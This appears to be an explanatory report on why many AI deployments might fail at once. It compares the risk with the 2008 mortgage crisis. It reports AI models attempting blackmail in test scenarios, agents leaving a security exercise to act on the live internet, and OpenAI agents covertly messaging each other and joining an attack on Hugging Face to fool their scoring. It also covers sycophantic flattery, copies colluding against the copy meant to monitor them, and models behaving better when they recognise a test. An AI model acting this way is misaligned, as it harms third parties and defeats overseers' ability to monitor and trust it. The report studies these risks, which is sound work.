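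Failures that look different can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same basic error of relying on a grid's overall size and ignoring how its values were arranged. Counting only the failures that coincided would miss much of this shared error, yet the same programs might all have failed together on a different set of inputs.

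### Gaps in the training data

Whether a second model helps also depends on why the first one failed. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study several firms that each need a classifier, such as one that approves loans, but share only one dataset. They ask whether that dataset can be used to train classifiers that rarely all make a mistake about the same person. Ideally, each firm would have a separate dataset, which would make the classifiers' mistakes about any one applicant independent.

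Some mistakes come from chance in the training process, such as random starting values. Training again on the same data with new random choices then gives another chance to avoid the mistake. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for replicable training procedures. A procedure is replicable if it nearly always produces the same classifier when its random choices stay the same, even from a different sample of data. The random choices therefore determine the result, rather than the particular sample, so new random choices can produce a different classifier. The chance that all the classifiers fail then shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

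In other cases the mistake comes from the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that is creditworthy but has an unusual financial history, and the dataset contains 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that it includes nobody from the group. Every classifier trained on that dataset may then reject the whole group, and training more classifiers on the same data does not help. The firms would need about 4.6 times as much data to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, and about 6.9 times as much to reduce it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this kind of increase in the data needed.

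Their results concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody has proved anything similar for large language models. Still, they suggest asking whether a second supplier's model learned from different data, since models from different companies have often learned from much of the same public text. If both models mishandle a rare kind of contract because hardly any examples of it are public, adding the second supplier is more like training again on the same data than training on new data.

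A check that works in a different way may do better. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones would, if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. A language model may misread a digit on a smudged invoice, while a ten-line program that adds up the items will detect that the total is wrong. Such tools catch only some kinds of error, and the adding program cannot test whether a contract clause is fair. They also rely on the same instructions as the models, so if the firm has written down the wrong tax rate, both suppliers' models and the adding program will approve the same wrong invoice.

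## One misaligned disposition in every copy of a model

All the failures described so far have been errors made while doing the job the user set, such as applying the wrong tax rate because someone wrote it down wrongly. A model can also work competently towards something that neither its developer nor its user wants, for example by cheating to get a high score on a test. If it tends to do this whenever certain conditions hold, it has a misaligned disposition.

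The usual remedies for errors may not work against a misaligned disposition. A more capable model misreads fewer invoices, but it is also better at carrying out an unwanted aim. Running the task again may correct a slip, but the model starts with the same disposition. If a second instance of the model checks the work, it may let misconduct pass for the same reason the first instance engaged in it.

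A developer copies a model by copying its weights, so every copy has the same disposition. Two copies with the same context (their instructions, the documents they have read and the work they have done so far) are equally likely to misbehave, although chance may still make them act differently.

### Why copies might fail together

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described in 2019 how dispositions might lead to what he called a correlated automation failure. Training favours models that score well, and a model that seeks influence would score well because performing well gets it used more widely. Christiano expected such models to behave as long as good behaviour brought them more influence. Once people depended on automated systems so heavily that they could not recover from a joint failure, many systems would lose that incentive at about the same time. He thought the failure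 would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a similar crisis. He also worried that if people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them.

One early objection was that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would keep the others in check. Defenders of the idea replied that defecting together does not require a firm agreement. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many military commanders became warlords in the same period.

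Christiano's argument did not require the systems to be copies, but Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced systems probably would be copies or close to it. Training such a model costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use an existing one. Those that trained their own would imitate a method that had already worked, since a failed attempt is expensive. He concluded that advanced AI systems would probably be either all aligned or all misaligned to about the same degree. He also thought that deceptive models might give no warning, because they could wait and defect together.

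Critics answered that similar training methods do not guarantee similar behaviour, because firms fine-tune models on different data. Hubinger thought that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model would only direct it to a particular task, without changing its aims. Experiments have since tested a similar claim.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) discuss the problem in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broader survey of how AI agents might affect one another. They expect many agents to run on a few similar models and therefore share failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Training on text that other models wrote could make the models more similar. They note that agents' choices can become correlated through communication or a common cause.

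Copies might even coordinate without exchanging messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hammond and colleagues explain that a player facing a near copy of itself may cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Such cooperation would be unwelcome between a model that does the work and a copy that is supposed to report its misconduct.

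### Random and conditional misbehaviour

Suppose a model performs a million tasks a day and misbehaves at random in one run out of 10,000. It will misbehave about 100 times a day, usually between 80 and 120, and the cases will be scattered among unrelated users. Now suppose another model misbehaves only under a condition that reaches all its instances on the same day, once every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. On that day, nine out of ten instances misbehave.

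| | At random | Only under a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on an ordinary day | about 100 | 0 |
| Cases on the day the condition holds | about 100 | about 900,000 |
| Long-run average per day | 100 | 90 |
| Chance that 10,000 tests on an ordinary day find a case | 63% | 0% |
| Failure correlation between two runs on the same day | 0 | 0.9 |

The long-run averages are nearly the same, but a support team that can handle 100 complaints a day could cope with only one of these models.

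The last row follows from the definition of failure correlation. Let c be the chance that the condition holds, and a the chance that an instance then misbehaves. One run fails with probability ca, and two runs both fail with probability ca². This gives

r = a(1 − c) / (1 − ca)

If the condition is rare, the failure correlation between copies, r, is almost equal to a, the share of copies that act when the condition arises. If the condition always holds, c is 1 and r is zero, as in the random case.

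The formula applies only if all the instances encounter the condition at the same time. If they encounter it at different times and for unrelated reasons, their failures are independent even though their weights are identical. Copying a disposition therefore gives every instance the same defect, but a shared trigger is still needed for them to fail together.

### What clean tests can rule out

Testers who find no misbehaviour can still estimate an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so n clean tests rule out any rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is three in 10,000, which would still allow 300 cases a day if the model handles a million tasks a day.

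The limit holds only under the conditions tested. For the model in the right-hand column, it is correct on ordinary days but useless once the condition arrives. A million tests without a failure would lower the limit to three in a million, but the risk on that day would be the same. Mortgage analysts had the same problem with loans made in 2002. Because house prices were still rising, highly leveraged loans defaulted no more often than others.

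Testers who know which condition triggers the misbehaviour can recreate it. Otherwise they have to rely on chance, and a condition present in one test out of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests. Some conditions are also hard to fake. In Christiano's account, models would misbehave once people could no longer recover, and a test can only simulate that. A capable model might recognise the simulation.

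### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one task can affect its behavior on others, which weakens the claim that AI failures arise task by task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws or stated a harmful intention. Afterwards the models gave some hostile or harmful answers to open questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment.

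*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers in that earlier work as about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open-weight coding model from the Qwen family. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the Qwen model, 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). Another AI model judged the answers, and its verdicts on misalignment matched GPT-4o's on 97.8% of 678 samples.

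Other researchers have found the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations made these models broadly misaligned. The models could still refuse directly harmful requests, so a safety test made up of such requests might miss the change. Betley and colleagues also trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a planted signal appeared in the prompt, so testing them without the signal would have shown nothing unusual.

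These experiments count against the idea that a fault stays within one task, since training on code changed answers about power and social questions. They also fit poorly with Hubinger's expectation that fine-tuning would leave a general model's aims alone, since a few thousand examples changed behaviour broadly, at least in these models. A firm's fine-tuning could give its own copies a disposition that no other customer's copies have. A disposition from the original developer's training would be much more widespread, though some customers' fine-tuning might weaken or remove it.

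The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained a general-purpose Qwen model on the insecure code. When they used LoRA, a cheap and common technique that trains a small set of added weights, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. When they adjusted all the model's weights on the same data, only 0.3% were. Because LoRA was the riskier method here, firms that never exchanged data could acquire similar faults by choosing it to save money.

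Related models may also be susceptible to the same fault. Drake and Eberstadt identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished misaligned answers from normal ones. When they added this pattern to a different model that shared only its initial training on general text with the original, about 2.8% of its answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random patterns of equal strength. In another test, removing a model's own pattern cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so the pattern accounted for only part of the behaviour.

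Attempted repairs can also make a model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the pattern while training it on bad medical advice, the share of its answers that were misaligned rose from about 24% to about 50%. Their results cover one model family, and some come from a single training run.

These experiments show that a single cause in training can affect many unrelated tasks, but none of them shows copies failing all at once. A misalignment rate of 5% over a varied set of questions is closer to the random column of the table than to the conditional one.

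### Separate runs under the same pressure

Tests that put instances under the same pressure come closer to the conditional case. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. In one scenario, a model handling email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

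The runs were separate, so no instance could influence another. If every copy of Claude Opus 4 faced a similar situation on the same day, and such situations were otherwise rare, the formula would give a failure correlation of about 0.96. But Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and real firms would seldom reproduce the whole situation, let alone on the same day. Developers have also since replaced these 2025 models.

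A less contrived example comes from *Incident Report* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The report describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a computer-security challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

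| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left material and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs were therefore partly connected, although nobody had designed them to be, so the 21% should not be treated as the chance that any given copy of Mythos 5 misbehaves.

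The conditions were also unusual, as AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. That looks like a condition of the kind described above, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed for a legitimate solution.

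### The agents that joined the Hugging Face attack

Many more instances took part in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks, each of which was supposed to work alone. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to beat in the intended way. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat, and some of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages.

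About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group cheat.

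The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 that joined were less than 4% of all the agents OpenAI launched, if there were at least 20,000, and about 58% of the 1,200 that used the board. Many of those 1,200 were not active when the attack took off, but of the 533 that were, over 90% joined. The last figure is the most relevant for a disposition that depends on a condition, because most of the other agents never faced the choice. Even then, at least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

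The 90% still doesn't measure what copies would do separately, because the agents read one another's messages, asked for help and assigned one another work. Wijk and colleagues found that participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent announced a successful way in and another confirmed it. During those hours, the information available to the agents changed while their weights stayed the same. The 533 agents therefore shouldn't be counted as 533 independent observations.

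Some of the similarity, however, appeared before the agents could have influenced each other. OpenAI had replaced the system on which earlier agents had left messages, which erased all the messages. Within a day of the restart, new agents had arrived at the same idea and were exchanging messages on the replacement. A few hours later, an agent that did not know about this channel also had the idea and set up the board that the attackers later used.

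The most likely explanation is a common cause, which could be the agents' shared weights, their similar tasks or the same software around them. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases. If so, their willingness to help one another could be a useful disposition that did harm in the wrong setting, without any hostile aim.

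The behaviour appeared in two models, both from OpenAI. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Since Sol accounted for about 10% of the agents on the board, its instances seem to have joined roughly half as often as the others. This comparison is rough because the two groups may have been active at different times.

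A cleaner experiment would show the same messages to many isolated instances and count how many chose to join. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.

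The cause matters for prevention. If messages turned a reluctant minority into a majority, better isolation would have prevented most of the harm. If nearly every instance would have joined on discovering the opportunity, isolation would have made joint action harder, but the instances would still have been willing to attack. The evidence suggests that both played a part but doesn't show how large each part was. It does rule out the agents having decided independently, because whether an agent joined depended heavily on what the others were doing.

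### Differences in context, tests and training

Copies of a model can be expected to behave less uniformly in ordinary use because they work in different contexts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was broad but uneven across questions. In AISI's tests, 34 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved no unsanctioned action. A copy that drafts letters for a dentist may never encounter the conditions that led to unsanctioned actions in the other nine.

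This is a good argument against expecting every copy to fail at the same moment. It is a weaker argument that the failures are independent, because the unevenness follows a pattern. Zhang and colleagues could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal response to each question beforehand. Some questions were therefore riskier than others for reasons already present in the model, as the tax form was in the earlier example. Varied contexts protect a buyer as long as they don't all change in the same direction. The condition that mattered at OpenAI, and in some of AISI's runs, was a task that seemed impossible to complete within the rules. Agents in ordinary firms could easily face such a task.

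The tests may also be misleading because they are artificial. AISI could not establish how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise, and a model that thinks nobody will get hurt may do things it would otherwise avoid, in which case the results exaggerate the danger. But a model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which makes clean results less reassuring. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. If a model does behave better in tests it recognises, the 3/n limit applies only to its behaviour under observation.

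Finally, developers train their models differently, so a disposition in one company's model might be absent from another's. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's runs fits this. The five models with no recorded misconduct are weaker evidence, because they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. Nine runs without misconduct rule out only rates above about 28% (the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few runs), so any of the five could have had the same 21% rate as Mythos 5.

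Using models with different training also helps only if they fail in different ways. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about defence in depth, the practice of combining several safety techniques because each one can fail. It applies to suppliers too. In Anthropic's experiment, models from five companies attempted blackmail in most runs, so a firm that had spread its work across all five would have had little protection in the situation tested.

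## Events that could make many AI deployments fail at once

A fault shared by every copy of a model can go years without causing harm if nothing triggers it. For mortgages, the trigger was a fall in house prices that nobody could stop, which affected nearly every loan and lasted for years.

Some events that could trigger shared faults in AI deployments resemble the 2008 fall in US house prices, while others resemble a product recall, which is milder. When a carmaker discovers a bad batch of brake hoses, the danger is limited to cars of that make and ends once garages have replaced the hoses.

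### A faulty update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users. According to VentureBeat (2025), it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained the decision in a statement on 29 April.

In that statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, OpenAI describes several changes in the update, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy, its term for this flattery and excessive agreement. If so, testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed the fault.

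OpenAI also tests promising models on a small number of users before a release. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the model. But people often enjoy hearing that they are right, so a flattering model could score well in these tests for the same reason that training had favoured it. If that happened, the training and the tests meant to check it had a common-mode failure.

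Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with "different goals than they want for it", since its guidelines have a section against sycophancy. On that view, the sycophantic update gave every instance of the model a mildly misaligned disposition. It affected conversations on any subject, which counts against the idea that AI failures arise separately in each task. But it did not affect other companies' models, and OpenAI could undo it by restoring the old version.

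The breadth of the failure also helped to end it quickly, because thousands of people saw the same odd behaviour in the same week and could tell each other about it. A less conspicuous fault might last much longer. Suppose an update raises a model's error rate in reading invoices from 1% to 1.5%. A firm with 200 invoices a month would see about three errors instead of two and suspect nothing. Across 1,000 such firms, errors would rise from about 2,000 a month to about 3,000. Chance could hardly explain a rise that large, since the standard deviation is about 45, but it may be nobody's job to add up the firms' errors. The developer knows when it changed the model but not which invoices were misread, and each firm knows only about its own errors.

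Some updates stop a service, which customers notice at once. OpenAI reports that one configuration change was incompatible with an internal service already in use. The change disrupted logins, conversations and image generation twice in one night, across ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding product Codex and the interface through which other firms use its models.

A model can also become unavailable without being faulty. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice of 12 June 2026 from Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access to the two models for all users in all regions to comply with a US export control directive. Customers could switch to other models, but products that depended on the two models' particular strengths all lost them on the same day. By September Anthropic was listing both models in its service notices again, so it had restored access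 for at least some customers.

### Outages at several companies

*Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported on the morning of 3 September 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down. It noted that three outages at once are unusual, although single outages are common. The companies' notices partly confirm the report. The times in the table come from Pulsetic's copies of those notices, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), and from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

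| Service | The company's description | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elevated errors on several models | 13:26 | 16:16 | Identified but not named |
| Grok | Models outage | 13:30 | about 17:00 | Outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Elevated errors | 14:58 | 16:55 | None in the notice |

Based on these times, all three services had problems at the same time for 78 minutes. Two of them had elevated errors rather than full outages, so some requests still succeeded. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Walker found no confirmation from Google.

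CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the companies named no common cause. Claude and Grok may both have been affected by a failure in Memphis. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for that failure, and Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to rent computing power from SpaceXAI there. According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic would take the entire capacity of one data centre in the city, with more than 220,000 processors. If Anthropic still had all of that capacity, Grok must have been running on other machines, and any common cause would have been something else the two services shared, such as a power supply or a network. Anthropic has not said whether the Memphis failure caused its outage.

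If Claude and Grok shared a point of failure, a firm that kept Grok as a backup for Claude could have lost both at once, even though it had a separate contract for each.

The trouble at OpenAI began more than an hour later. ITPro reports an unconfirmed theory among users that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, and a shift in users could cause an overload. If three equal services each have a quarter of their capacity to spare, and two fail completely and all their users move to the third, its traffic triples to more than twice its capacity. But Claude and Grok had not failed completely, and OpenAI told Wired that the cause was a "routing error", which may have had nothing to do with extra traffic.

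Chance is also hard to rule out. Suppose each service has trouble 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month, in spells that average two hours. If the spells are independent, all three services will be in trouble together about once in 75 years. If each has trouble 3% of the time, this will happen about once in three years. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes an earlier case in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity failed on the same morning. Two such mornings in little more than two years suggest either that the services are in trouble fairly often or that their failures are not independent.

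One earlier incident had a documented cause outside the AI company. According to OpenAI (2026), failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the interface that other firms use on 23 July 2026. Service recovered after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of traffic then caused a second disruption. The incident lasted nearly seven hours in total.

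An outage can therefore be very broad and almost simultaneous, but outages so far have been short, and users notice them immediately. A model that has stopped also can't put wrong figures into a company's accounts. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, observes that switching to another provider helps little when several fail together. This is a serious problem for a service that cannot wait, such as an emergency line, but it matters very little to an office that can finish its reports in the afternoon instead of the morning.

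### False information that many agents read

Agents that all read the same news can go wrong at the same time, even if the models and machines haven't changed. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market after measuring how alike their seven models were. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they calculated the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two models' trades across 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the recent trend, the volatility, analysts' views, and the gap between price and true value.

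The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by an exam in knowledge and reasoning or by a public ranking based on users' preferences. Capability and shared supplier together accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs when they used the exam and 48% when they used the ranking. Having the same supplier made no significant difference with either measure. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more suppliers does not address the main cause of correlated failure.

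That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The eight listed models include two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same supplier. That is far too few to show that the supplier doesn't matter. The result for capability is probably also less certain than it looks, because each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. That result does agree with what Goel and colleagues found with more than 100 models.

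Ross and colleagues simulated a market with 100 rounds of trading in one asset. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders placed random orders, and the rest were copies of a single language model that received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. The price rose when buy orders exceeded sell orders. They mainly measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

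When the information was honest, the price stayed closer to the true value as models replaced more of the random traders. With no random traders left, the average error was about 1.3 for a small Gemini model, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order matched how boldly each model traded on a given gap between price and value. The agents all behaved alike, but this did no harm here because all of them were correct.

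In another experiment, every agent read eight comments in every round. In one version the comments were ordinary market chatter with conflicting views, and the models still beat the random traders. In the other version all eight comments said that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100. An agent that cuts the value by 25% gets 90, so it sells when it should buy.

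The tracking error then rose with the share of language models. When they made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order the models placed had moved the price in the right direction with the ordinary chatter, but with the misleading comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of those from Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

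The design made this outcome likely. The comments were unanimous and continuous, and they included an instruction, so the experiment tested instruction-following as well as susceptibility to a false story. In a real market, somebody who doubted the story could profit by buying the underpriced asset. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with only three random starting points (five in the experiment with honest information) and acknowledge that a market with one asset and an externally fixed value is a simplification. They also did not test whether a market with a mix of different models would resist the false story better.

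The experiment is still the closest of these cases to 2008 in one respect. The same dependence that helped when the information was good did the damage when it was bad, and someone who saw only the honest rounds would have recommended more AI traders. Similarly, rising house prices had protected weak mortgages until falling prices exposed them.

False information can spread within minutes and reach models from every supplier. It usually lasts only until someone corrects it, although some false stories survive for years. Outside finance, agents that do unrelated work rarely read the same pages. A false report about a company's earnings could mislead every trading agent that reads it without affecting a hospital's appointment system.

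### An attack that works on many models

Attackers look for inputs that make a model do something its developer tried to prevent. If each model needs its own attack, a criminal who wants to compromise a hundred products has a great deal of work to do. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of how much work:

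systemic robustness = (fewest attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the models) / (number of models)

Suppose an attacker wants to break 85% of 20 models, or 17 of them. If one attack works on all 17, the measure is 1/20, or 0.05. If every attack works on only one model, the attacker needs 17 attacks and the measure is 17/20, or 0.85. Each model could be equally easy to attack in both cases, so testing models one at a time would not tell the two cases apart.

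The team first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Many more distinct attacks were needed against a group with varied designs and training than against a group whose members differed only in their starting values. The team then trained 20 of the varied programs further on the answers of one teacher model. The number of attacks needed to succeed against 85% of them fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual programs hardly changed, so an audit of each program separately would not have revealed the drop.

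Language models showed a change in the same direction. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained on answers attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus, had lower estimated systemic robustness as a group than the models they came from. The Claude group included open models from five developers. A buyer who chose models from two of these developers would normally be counted as having two suppliers, even though both models were trained on answers attributed to the same teacher model.

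The tests assumed an attacker with full access to the models, which is realistic for models that anyone can download but not for those a company keeps on its own servers. The measure is also an estimate, because a search can miss a smaller set of attacks that would have worked, and may do so more often in some groups than in others.

Unlike a fall in house prices, an attack happens when somebody chooses. An attacker who has found a widespread weakness can keep it secret and use it everywhere on the same day, perhaps when staff are on holiday, so a lack of past failures is weak evidence that the risk is low. But defenders can look for the weakness first. Developers can repair models on their own servers fairly quickly, but they can't repair copies that other firms have downloaded, so the same weakness may be fixed within days in some products and remain for years in others.

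### A change in the work

A model can also start failing because the world has changed. When the tax form in the earlier example spread to millions more people, the model stayed the same but its failures rose sixfold. Many other changes could do this, including a new law, an epidemic, or a war that diverts shipping and fills customs offices with unusual paperwork.

A rule change can affect every supplier because all their models learned from text written before it. Suppose a government raises the allowance that workers can claim for driving their own cars. On the day the new rate takes effect, models from different companies may all give the old one. A product that looks up the current rate will be right, but many products won't look it up, and their developers may assume the model's answer is current.

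In this example people have months of warning, and the fix is one line in the model's instructions. But each firm has to make the fix itself, and while careful firms will do so before the change, careless ones may never do it. A war or an epidemic gives less warning, and people may not know at first which tasks have become difficult. It could also give models many more tasks that they cannot complete within the rules, the condition under which OpenAI's agents began to cheat.

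Mortgage analysts had a house-price index, but nothing comparable exists for the mix of tasks that firms give to AI. Developers can see what kinds of request arrive, so they could produce a monthly table of them, which would show whether unfamiliar work was growing. The table would not show which answers were wrong, but in the tax example it might have alerted everyone before the errors accumulated.

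### One shock or several

The table compares the triggers with the fall in house prices. The entries below the first row are judgements based on a few cases.

| Trigger | Breadth | How quickly it strikes | Duration | Visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in house prices | Nearly all US mortgages | Over years | About six years | Variable known, size of fall unexpected |
| Faulty update | One developer's users | Hours to days | Days if conspicuous, otherwise months | Rarely |
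| Outage | One company, or several that share infrastructure | Minutes | Hours | Shared infrastructure sometimes is |
| False information | Agents that read the same sources | Minutes to days | Until someone corrects it | Hardly ever |
| Attack | Models with a common origin | Whenever the attacker chooses | Days, or years for downloaded copies | Only if defenders find the weakness first |
| Change in the work | Most models older than the change | One day to several months | Weeks to years | Laws yes, epidemics hardly |

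Faulty updates and outages are like recalls, because a company can usually end them. A change in the work the systems do is most like a macro shock, because it can affect systems from many suppliers for a long time and no single company can reverse it. False information can affect a similar range of systems, but usually for less time. An attack is like a macro shock at first, then like a series of recalls as each operator repairs its own copies.

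Duration can matter more than drama. The number of extra failures is roughly

tasks per day × share of tasks affected × rise in the failure rate × days until repair

Suppose firms give AI a million tasks a day. An outage that stops half of them for three hours causes about 62,500 failures. An update that affects a fifth of the tasks and raises their failure rate by 30 percentage points for four days causes 240,000. A change in the work that affects four fifths of the tasks and raises their failure rate by only five points, but lasts 200 days, causes eight million. These numbers are invented, but they show that the event that makes the news may not be the one that causes the most failures.

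Many AI deployments can fail together even without a single dominant variable like house prices. In the one-factor model, the common factor can be the sum of several independent factors. If every deployment depends on all of them, their latent correlations add up, so four factors with a latent correlation of 0.05 each have the same effect as one with 0.20. With a latent correlation of 0.20 and an average failure rate of 5%, 38% of deployments fail in the worst year in 1,000.

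Spreading work over many suppliers protects only against causes of failure specific to one supplier. If updates and outages are of this kind, while false information and changes in the work affect everyone, the latent correlation between deployments at different suppliers is 0.10. About 24% of deployments then fail in the worst year in 1,000, down from 38% but still more than four times the 5.7% expected if failures were independent.

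The sum assumes that each factor varies along a bell curve, so several moderately bad ones can combine into a terrible year. Many triggers instead either occur or don't. If four independent triggers each have a 2% chance of occurring in a given year, at least one occurs in about 8% of years, but two or more occur together in only about one year in 430. Several triggers of this kind would make bad years more frequent without making the worst ones much worse, unless one trigger tends to cause another. Users suspected such a link when ChatGPT failed after Claude and Grok.

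## How simultaneous failures become large losses

The total harm from simultaneous failures depends on how much harm each one does and on whether the first losses cause others. In 2008, missed mortgage payments would have hurt investors in any case, but the losses multiplied as they spread through banks, insurers and lenders.

Suppose each dollar of loss causes another g dollars, and each of those causes g more. For g below 1, the total loss per dollar is

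1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

If each dollar lost in a joint failure causes g dollars of further losses, which spread in the same way, the total loss depends on g. When g is 0, the total is just the cost of the failed work. When g is 0.5, the total is twice that cost, and when g is 0.8, it is five times that cost. When g is 1 or more, losses keep growing until something outside the process, such as a government rescue, stops them.

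### From mortgage losses to a financial crisis

Much of the amplification came from borrowing. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers held around $30 of assets for every dollar of their own capital. Suppose a bank owns $30 billion of securities and has borrowed $29 billion to buy them. A 1% fall in their price costs it $300 million and leaves $700 million of capital. To get back to thirty to one, the bank has to shrink to $21 billion, so it must sell $8.7 billion of securities, or 29 times its loss. An investor who had bought the securities with savings would also lose 1% but could wait to sell. The bank's sales push prices down, which causes losses at every other bank with similar holdings.

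Many of the loans that financed these holdings lasted only a day or a few weeks, so nervous lenders could force a sale by refusing to renew them. The holdings were also concentrated. Several large banks, including UBS, had kept tens of billions of dollars of the AAA claims on CDOs, even though dividing mortgage pools into bonds was supposed to spread the risk among thousands of investors.

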